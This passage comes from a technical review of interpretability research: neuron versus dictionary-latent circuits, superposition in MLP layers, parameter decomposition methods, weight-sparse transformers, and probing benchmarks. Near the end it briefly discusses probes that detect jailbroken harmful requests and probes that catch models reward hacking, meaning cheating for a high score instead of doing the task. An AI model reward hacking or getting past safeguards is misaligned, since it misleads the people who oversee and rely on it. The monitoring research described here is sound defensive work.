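where m(none) is the score when all the units have their average values. Suppose the full model favours the correct verb by 4 points and the fully averaged model by 0. A circuit that gives 3.8 points alone then has a faithfulness of 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same fraction but averages out the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

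Arora and colleagues found two reasons why neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons. The first is that those comparisons used the entries of the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output weights mix the activations together to produce that output, which has no privileged basis. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second reason is the method for estimating influence. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the paired sentence, and averages the effect of a small change at each step. These averages can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their current values, as attribution graphs do. A unit's score is the change in its activation multiplied by its effect in this simplified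 model. RelP also corrects a form of double counting. When a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, the ordinary calculation credits each factor with the full product of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so they add up to 6.

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE latents. The team used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

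Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' state capitals experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons could change the model's answer. Being able to edit an intermediate step therefore isn't evidence for latents in particular, since it can be done with neurons too.

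These results seem to conflict with Li and Subramani's study, where neuron circuits contained about ten times as many units as latent circuits. But they selected the most influential 10% of units on each example, so the size of their circuits partly reflects that rule. Arora and colleagues measured how many units it takes to reproduce the behaviour. The attention layers ran as usual, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The test sentences were also short and built from templates, so harder tasks may need many more neurons.

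### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Choosing between "like" and "likes" uses very little of what a model knows. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

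We can convert this 2.9% rise in loss into lost training compute, as Bushnaq proposed for dictionaries. It corresponds to about 44% less compute, using the same relationship between loss and compute as in the earlier example. The largest dictionary for GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 90% less compute, even though it replaced the activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough because the models and the numbers of active units differ, but it suggests that keeping only the strongest neurons damages a model much less than using an SAE's reconstruction.

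The experiment supports the claim that neurons are sparse, but sparse neurons aren't necessarily describable. In the toy network that computed absolute values, the neurons were highly polysemantic precisely when the inputs were sparsest.

The sparsity figure also leaves out some of the active neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai, a group of pseudonymous researchers, point out that the model has a shared expert, which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons, which implies that the shared expert has about 500. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, they had to keep 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

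They then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
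|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The limit is slightly stricter for larger models, because the same percentage of their lower normal loss is a smaller absolute increase. Even so, nobody who hopes to read everything behind a prediction can read 286,000 neurons for every token, however clear each one is. The falling share is more relevant to whether individual neurons are selective, and larger models look better on that measure.

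In a mixture of experts, some of the neurons' selectivity may come from the router. If an expert receives only tokens from computer code, its neurons will seem to specialize in code even if they would respond to many other things. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet tested this on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

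An average loss can also hide large effects on unusual text. If a model's normal loss is 2, a 2.9% rise is an increase of 0.058 per token. That could be a negligible change on every token, or it could come entirely from 1% of tokens, where the probability of the correct token would typically fall by a factor of about 330. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters argues that how easy a network is to interpret depends on the text researchers use to test it. A major purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tested, and a neuron that seems unimportant on ordinary text might matter in those situations.

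### What a neuron reads and what it writes

Tigges and colleagues also tried to understand each neuron by its computational role, rather than by whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. When a neuron activated strongly, they traced which earlier neurons caused it to fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that was responsible for nearly all of their effect.

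This is a reasonable change, because two texts with nothing obvious in common can require the same computation. But it makes the claim harder to compare with earlier ones, because a neuron that older studies would have called polysemantic may now count as having a single mode. According to the paper, some neurons are still polysemantic, and some modes are rare. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes.

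AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in three main ways:

- Detection: a model given only the description judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation on each token where it fires strongly. Replacing the ablated activation with the prediction undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo.
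- Synthesis: a model used the description to write new text. The text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is the weakest of these because, as with latents, near misses would be a harder test than random text. The simulation test is more demanding because the prediction has to be accurate enough for the rest of the model to use. The synthesis test is also impressive, since a description that merely fitted the known examples would be unlikely to lead to examples with stronger activations. But all of this evidence is mainly about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of their activations, and that the neurons' descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker.

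*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what neurons write to the residual stream. It interprets neurons' output weights with the J-lens, a tool for translating directions into words. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why this gives a different picture from earlier studies. It fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name "John". But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John". It does this only with negative activations, which add the opposite of its output weights, so someone who checked only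 positive activations would also miss its role.

This is some of the best evidence against superposition among neurons. If two unrelated features shared a neuron, its output weights should often push the model towards both, and other neurons would have to cancel the wrong one. Shone and Dunlap rarely saw such mixtures. But their test covers only what the J-lens can detect, and a direction could also carry information that doesn't correspond to any word.

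They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. This makes circuits easier to trace, because researchers don't have to translate the outputs again at every layer.

None of these studies repeats Anthropic's direct comparisons, which found latents easier to interpret than neurons but relied mainly on the text that activates a unit. Nobody has yet shown how latents and neurons would compare if researchers used the newer tools on both. A fair test needs the same measure for both. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) propose a candidate that measures how distinctly a unit responds to different concepts. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance to compare the unit's full distribution of activations for one concept with its distribution for another. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical and largest when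 they don't overlap. Unlike a list of the strongest examples, such a measure would also take weak activations into account.

### Is there superposition in the MLP layer?

Even if neurons don't store unrelated features together, the residual stream might. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, the independent researcher Linda Linsefors (2026) expects typical transformers to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

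The main argument is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. We can estimate the noise using Chughtai and Bushnaq's layer of 40,000 neurons, which computes 80,000 functions using ten neurons for each, so each neuron helps compute 20 functions. This is called computation in superposition because the layer computes more functions than it has neurons. We assume the layer recovers a function's value by averaging its ten neurons, then adds the function's direction, scaled by that average, to the residual stream.

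1. One function is active at strength 1, so its ten neurons are on.
2. Each of those neurons also serves 19 other functions. About 190 inactive functions therefore have one of their ten neurons on, and their averages come out at 0.1 instead of 0.
3. The layer writes these 190 errors to the stream along nearly perpendicular directions, so their squared lengths add up to 190 × 0.1², or 1.9.
4. The correct output has a squared length of 1, so the total error is longer than the signal.

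Overlap in the residual stream is easier to tolerate, because the neurons that read from it can filter out small values. Suppose 100 features of strength 1 are active in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. A neuron that detects a different, inactive feature will typically receive interference of about √(100/4,096), or 0.16, from the active ones. If it fires only above 0.5, it will fire wrongly about 0.07% of the time.

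The MLP neurons have no such threshold between them and the stream, so the layer writes its errors to the stream along with its results. If each of the 100 features adds the errors calculated above, the typical disturbance grows to √(290/4,096), or 0.27. The next neuron then fires by mistake about 3% of the time, more than 40 times as often as it would without those errors, and its mistakes add to those of later layers.

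A trained network might learn better output weights than this simple average, so the calculation doesn't rule out computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues' small network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. But that was a single computation, and its errors didn't pass through dozens of further layers.

Linsefors gives three other reasons. First, the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do, because it usually has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons and has to carry the results of many layers at once. Second, the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains from superposition. Third, a method that splits a model's weights into components yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

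Other evidence is mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which describes probes for more than 100 features in seven language models, agrees with Linsefors about the middle layers, where some neurons seem dedicated to a single higher-level feature of the context. But it concludes that early layers represent many features in superposition, using combinations of a few neurons. As recently as August 2026, Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also assumed that neurons are polysemantic and that dictionaries are a way to deal with this.

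If MLP neurons aren't in superposition, we need another explanation of how a model can store more facts than it has neurons, a question Linsefors also raises. Shone and Dunlap's work suggests that models store facts in combinations of neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. The "John" neuron, for example, helps with both the Gospel and the password cracker. A thousand neurons that each stand for one concept form about 166 million groups of three, so a model could identify a huge number of facts by combining them. In this kind of distributed representation, just as separate neurons for shapes and colours together describe a red square, each neuron remains readable even though no single neuron holds the fact.

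### From readable neurons to an explanation

The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes several sceptics who doubt that readable neurons bring us much closer to understanding a model. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Nanda calls the work interesting but says it doesn't significantly change the big picture.

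Hilton's estimate may seem to contradict the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but they measure different things. Chughtai and Bushnaq's other example, a group of ten neurons that computes x², shows how both could be true. For values of x between 0 and 1, the neurons could work like this:

x² ≈ 0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9)

Every neuron here has a simple and complete description, such as "the amount by which x exceeds 0.3". Someone could learn all ten descriptions without noticing that the layer squares x. The squaring appears only when we combine the neurons using their output weights, and the later layers receive only the combination.

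The same may be true of the steps in a model's reasoning. Arora and colleagues found that sets of neurons, rather than single ones, represented the step from a city to its state. If later layers respond to the total contribution of a set, the variable they use is a direction in the residual stream, which is what a feature is supposed to be. Neurons would then be good units for describing how the model computes the variable but not for describing the variable itself.

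Neurons also cover only part of a transformer. Attention heads read from the residual stream, which contains token embeddings and the output of other heads as well as the output of neurons. Connections between neurons pass through the stream too, so replacing latents with readable neurons wouldn't remove interference weights.

Neurons can be useful even without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text and steer models without first training a dictionary. Cammarata agrees that the findings are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

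## Should the weights be decomposed instead?

Latents and neurons both describe activations, which a model calculates using its weights. Training adjusts the weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that activations alone can reveal a model's variables, so they prefer to look for units in the weights. Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and others have developed this idea since 2025, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire. Their approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that add up to the originals, so that as few components as possible matter for any one input.

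Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that decomposing the weights requires fewer assumptions about how a model computes. A transcoder is wider than the MLP layer it imitates, so it may reach the same outputs in a way that layer couldn't, but any combination of parameter components is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. The approach also works on attention layers, and several components can act together as one unit, so it doesn't have to split a circular representation into segments.

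The approach assumes that a model uses only some of its weights at a time. This is plausible because a neuron's output weights have no effect when the neuron is off. Similarly, a component that reads one direction contributes nothing when the activations are perpendicular to that direction.

### How the method works

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, kept the top few, and trained their sum to reproduce the model's output. Each component was as large as the whole model, so 1,000 components took 1,000 times the memory. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components should be active, and gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

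Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a version called SPD that avoids all three problems. It has four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of C components, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ. Given an activation vector a, component c calculates (v_c·a)u_c. In other words, it measures a along the direction v_c and writes that amount of u_c. C can exceed the number of rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
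2. For each input x, use small trained networks to predict each component's causal importance g_c(x), from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each component, and multiply the component by the mask m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x))r_c. A necessary component keeps its full strength, while a removable one can end up at any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model with the masked weights W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ, and compare its output with the original model's.

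Matrices of this kind, with one direction to read and one to write, have rank one and take little memory. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its components needs only 3,840 numbers. (The papers call these subcomponents, and use "component" for groups of them that work together.)

Training adjusts the components and the importance predictions together to minimize

L = L_faithfulness + β₁L_reconstruction + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_minimality

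- L_faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- L_reconstruction is the difference between the outputs of the masked and original models.
- L_layerwise is the same, but with masks in only one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- L_minimality is the sum of |g_c(x)|ᵖ over all the components. Without it, the method could call every component necessary.

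Partially removing components at random is a stricter test than deleting them. Suppose one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so a method that only deleted components could classify both as unimportant. But if random masks scale the components to 0.8 and 0.3 of their original size, the output changes by 1.5, so SPD has to mark both as important.

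The same losses discourage the splitting seen in dictionaries. Suppose a layer passes the points of a circle through unchanged. A transcoder can cover the circle with 100 latents, each handling a short arc. If we instead split the layer's weights into 100 equal components along evenly spaced directions, each must have a strength of only 0.02 for them to sum to the original weights. One component alone therefore reproduces only 2% of a point's length.

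If the decomposition gave all 100 components full strength, it would need others to subtract the excess, which would be 49 times the original weights. Random masks would then produce an error averaging about twelve times the correct output. Two perpendicular components reproduce the weights with no excess to subtract, so they avoid this error.

### Toy networks with known answers

The toy model that stores five features in two dimensions provides a clear test. Its matrix W has five columns, one for each feature's direction. When only feature 2 is active, the model uses only column 2, so the correct components are five matrices that each contain one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If the directions have length one and are 72 degrees apart, starting from the horizontal axis, the second component has

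u = (0.31, 0.95) and v = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

Of SPD's 20 available components, five matched the five columns and the other fifteen shrank to almost nothing. The five matching components had directions correct to three decimal places, and their lengths averaged 99.3% of the true values, compared with about 90% for APD. The team then added an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, to the middle of the network. SPD used two components for it, the minimum for two dimensions, while APD failed on this network.

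Another toy network had to approximate 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 components, one for each function, so the method can find more components than there are neurons. Nobody was sure of the correct way to split the matrix leading out of the neurons. APD had split it into about 100 parts, but SPD found 50 components that acted together as a single unit. The team considers SPD's split more accurate, partly because it reproduces the network's calculations more cleanly.

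### Splitting up a language model

The 2026 work studied a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, but not the token embeddings, which hold the rest.

Random masks were too weak a test for this model. After training with random masks alone, the team could still find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random masks did. The new version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the values of r_c that increase the error most, and trains the components to withstand them.

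VPD also adds a penalty that favors splitting up a component that does unrelated jobs. If a component is necessary at s positions in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to s·log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 4,484 for one component that is necessary at 500 positions, but totals about 3,986 for two components that are necessary at 250 positions each.

Of the 38,912 components available, 9,972 were in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, so there were fewer components in use across all the matrices than neurons in the MLP layers alone. This is the decomposition that Linsefors, who worked on VPD, cites as evidence against superposition among neurons. It would be stronger evidence if the components accounted for everything the model does, but the team's measurements show that they don't:

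| Weights used | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss. Removing every component with an importance of 0 raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, which typically makes the correct token about 20% less likely. So these components matter slightly, at least in combination. VPD recovers about as much as the GPT-4 dictionary's 10%. It replaces every layer instead of one, but in a far smaller model.

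Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders for the same model. VPD gave a lower loss for a given number of active units when each method used its usual training objective, but not when the transcoders were also trained to match the model's final output. However, those transcoders were brittle. Some that were trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, but by about 3 when each layer received the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested, which suggests that its components depend less on compensating for particular errors.

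In the attention layers, most components were spread over several heads. For example, one query component and one key component in the second layer together made the model attend to recent tokens. Both mattered at nearly every position. Removing their interaction eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. Studying each head separately would have split this mechanism into several parts.

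### Six components or 150?

The search for damaging masks also changed the team's view of circuits. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The team found six components that raise this to 0.895 on their own. Some carry the information that the princess is female to the next position, and the others detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun.

The six components are only a partial explanation. When the team searched for the most damaging way to set the other components, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six are enough to promote "her" but not to hold back other parts of the model that promote different words. A circuit chosen to withstand the search had 150 components, and the probability still fell to 0.443. For "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 components reappeared at the same positions.

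Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are too small for the same reason. But 150 may be too many, because the most damaging masks put the model in a state it would never enter by itself. The team accepts that the search can be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused components each add noise of +0.01 or −0.01 to an output. The noise typically adds up to about 0.3 in either direction, but if the search removes every component that adds negative noise, the total is about 5. To limit this, the team evaluates VPD with the same masks on every text in a batch, so the search can't choose masks that fit the noise in one text.

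Even under this restriction, the decomposition is fragile. The KL divergence between the masked and original models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much a faithful explanation needs.

Direct editing is another test of whether the components are useful parts. The team changed what one component writes to make the model complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. The team had also chosen this task because a few components seemed dedicated to it.

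### Does the same model always give the same parts?

Components vary with the random seed, as latents do. Between VPD runs that differed only in their seeds, the closest matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions that components read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with about 0.13 for untrained components. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, at 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones, but those trained on the model's final output scored 0.44 and 0.35, respectively. Two components are the same only if they both read and write the same directions, and the similarity between whole components was 0.28.

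Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between seeds. This is a reasonable defence of VPD as a tool, but it means giving up the hope of finding the parts that training put there, which was one of the main reasons to decompose the weights.

The number of components is more stable. When the team varied the number available by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above), while the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the dictionary's size. Other settings still affect how finely the method divides the weights. If the minimality penalty is too weak, too many components are active at once, and if the frequency penalty is too weak, components combine unrelated functions. In SPD, too strong a minimality penalty split components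 that belonged together, though the team later traced most of this to masks that could become negative.

Grouping components into larger units also requires choosing a setting, α, which determines how often two equally common components must be needed together for the team's method to merge them. With 10,000 groups, the threshold is about 13% of the time if α is 1 and 60% if α is 10. The team did not tune α carefully and mostly studied components individually.

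The method also needs different components to matter on different inputs. If two mechanisms are both necessary on every input, the importance predictions can't distinguish them. This could be a problem for general reasoning skills that a model uses almost all the time.

Splitting the matrices also leaves the nonlinearities unexplained. Many components can feed into one neuron, and the neuron's output depends on their total, so we can't work out the effect of each component separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly components influence each other on one prompt, but not the function that connects them. Preliminary results suggest these interactions may be simpler than they could have been.

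### The cost of larger models

VPD takes a lot of compute even for a small model. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens, so training this network alone took about twice as much compute as training the original model. Running the masked model repeatedly adds to this. Researchers also have to adjust about six settings for each new model.

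Decomposing only what a particular task uses takes less work and makes larger models more practical to study, but it doesn't give a complete inventory of a model's mechanisms. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey use one large component for everything outside the chosen task and decompose only the part used for the task. They report finding reproducible circuits in small language models and extracting a smaller model that handles only CSS, the code that controls how web pages look.

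Most of the evidence for parameter decomposition comes from the people who developed it. A separate paper, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), applied SPD to a toy transformer and part of GPT-2. It predates VPD, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that no earlier application of SPD had tested whether the results hold under the most damaging masks.

### Training with mostly zero weights

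Another approach is to train a model whose weights are readable from the start. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) describes transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so people can follow them one by one.

For several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task in a weight-sparse model and in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. When the researchers removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on its task fell severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. However, this test doesn't cover the partial combinations that VPD's search covers.

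A model of a given size predicts text less well when most of its weights are zero, so it has to be much larger to match a dense model. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix needs about 32 times as many rows and columns to have as many nonzero weights as a dense one. Standard chips usually multiply by the zeros too, so the larger matrix takes about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the dense one.

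*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers could be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. So the interpretability comes from the sparse training, and we can't expect it in the weights of ordinary models.

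The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that convert one model's activations into the other's. They trained the pair to predict text well even when some layers came from the sparse model and the rest from the dense one. A sparse model could then help explain a dense one, but like a transcoder, it would be a trained replacement that might not work the way the original does.

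## Do features help in practical work on models?

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one. They usually rely on reconstruction and description scores, but partly random dictionaries and random networks can also score well. Practical tasks offer another kind of evidence. If latents are a model's own variables, they should help people detect a concept, change the model's behaviour or find a hidden flaw, and do so better than methods that ignore those variables.

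Success or failure on a practical task is weak evidence about whether features are the right unit. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran one of the best-known comparisons in 2025, point out that a success may come from an unusually suitable task and a failure from an unsuitable one. A method can also succeed with the wrong unit. In the model that computes with colour and shape separately, a "red square" latent would detect red squares perfectly. Successful steering is no more conclusive, since Hewitt could steer towards four different tasks with one vector.

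Even the right units can be poor at detecting a concept. Suppose a dictionary contains exactly the model's features, and the concept we want to detect raises each of 100 independent features by 0.3 standard deviations. If we have one text with the concept and one without, and guess that the concept is in the text where a single feature is higher, we will be right only 58% of the time. Adding up 20 features raises this to 83%, and adding up all 100 raises it to 98%. An ordinary probe can use all 100, so it will beat a probe limited to a few features even though the features are correct.

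### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues looked for a task on which latents should have an advantage. They trained probes to detect harmful user requests, even those containing a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safeguards). They expected a probe built on a few latents to capture the essential concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training examples, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

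The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included one of four jailbreaks. The team also made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks such as repeating a request in capitals.

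The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector, scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the best single latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could fit them and did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

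These probes had problems beyond their small number of latents. When the team trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar kinds, the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that was present in the model's activations.

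The dictionary helped the team clean up its data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. Removing such differences probably helped the ordinary probe too, so the final scores understate what the dictionary contributed.

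After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team made basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had overinvested in it. The team still expected SAEs to be useful for some things, especially exploring unexplained behaviour. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse engineering to working directly on safety problems.

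Ordinary probes have become practical monitoring tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes are efficient enough to run in real time.

### Scarce, unbalanced and wrong labels

Harmful intent is only one concept, and perhaps a vague one. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They focused on conditions where ordinary probes should struggle. An activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe has enough weights to separate almost any 1,024 examples perfectly, even with random labels. A probe restricted to 16 latents is much less able to fit noise.

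For each task, the team chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. It compared these SAE probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations. It varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%.

A researcher with a new task doesn't know in advance which method will work best. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this by picking the method with the best validation score for each task and then measuring it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes available slightly lowered the average test score. Adding options can hurt because validation scores are partly luck,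 so with more methods to choose from, a mediocre one is more likely to score best.

With scarce or unbalanced data, the procedure picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average test score did not meaningfully improve. Wrong labels make validation scores unreliable, so with mislabeled data the team directly compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The SAE probe did no better.

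SAE probes also often did worse when the test examples differed systematically from the training examples. In one task, the team trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested them in another language. The eight latents with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that a language model judged most relevant raised the score by 0.024. Doing the same on another task raised it by 0.052, but a third task seemed to need all eight latents. Readable descriptions can therefore help researchers find some of a probe's mistakes, although the gains here were small.

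*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, reports that latents repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger baseline. For example, an earlier study at Anthropic had found latents slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology. It used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method could beat probes that read only the last token, but it did not consistently beat probes that learn which tokens to attend to.

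Latents also helped the team find errors in datasets. One predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels, because many of those labels were wrong. A dictionary makes this kind of checking convenient, but the team could also find similar problems by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for both detecting concepts and steering. Its steering test gives a model an ordinary instruction and tries to make the response include a chosen concept. A language model then rates the response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three things: whether it is fluent, whether it follows the instruction and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

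score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. This scoring penalizes steering that forces a concept into the text at the expense of everything else. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than simple baselines. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than either SAEs or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights.

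The success of prompting is weak evidence for or against features. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a model will write about baseball when asked, whatever units it uses to represent baseball. Prompting is the right baseline for controlling a model, but checking whether a latent has the effect its description predicts is a more useful way to test whether latents are real variables.

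One reply to *AxBench* is that researchers chose the wrong latents. A latent that responds to a topic doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. In 2025, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued that SAEs steer well if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output. In a May 2026 note, Anthropic similarly proposes using a latent's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether the latent will steer the output.

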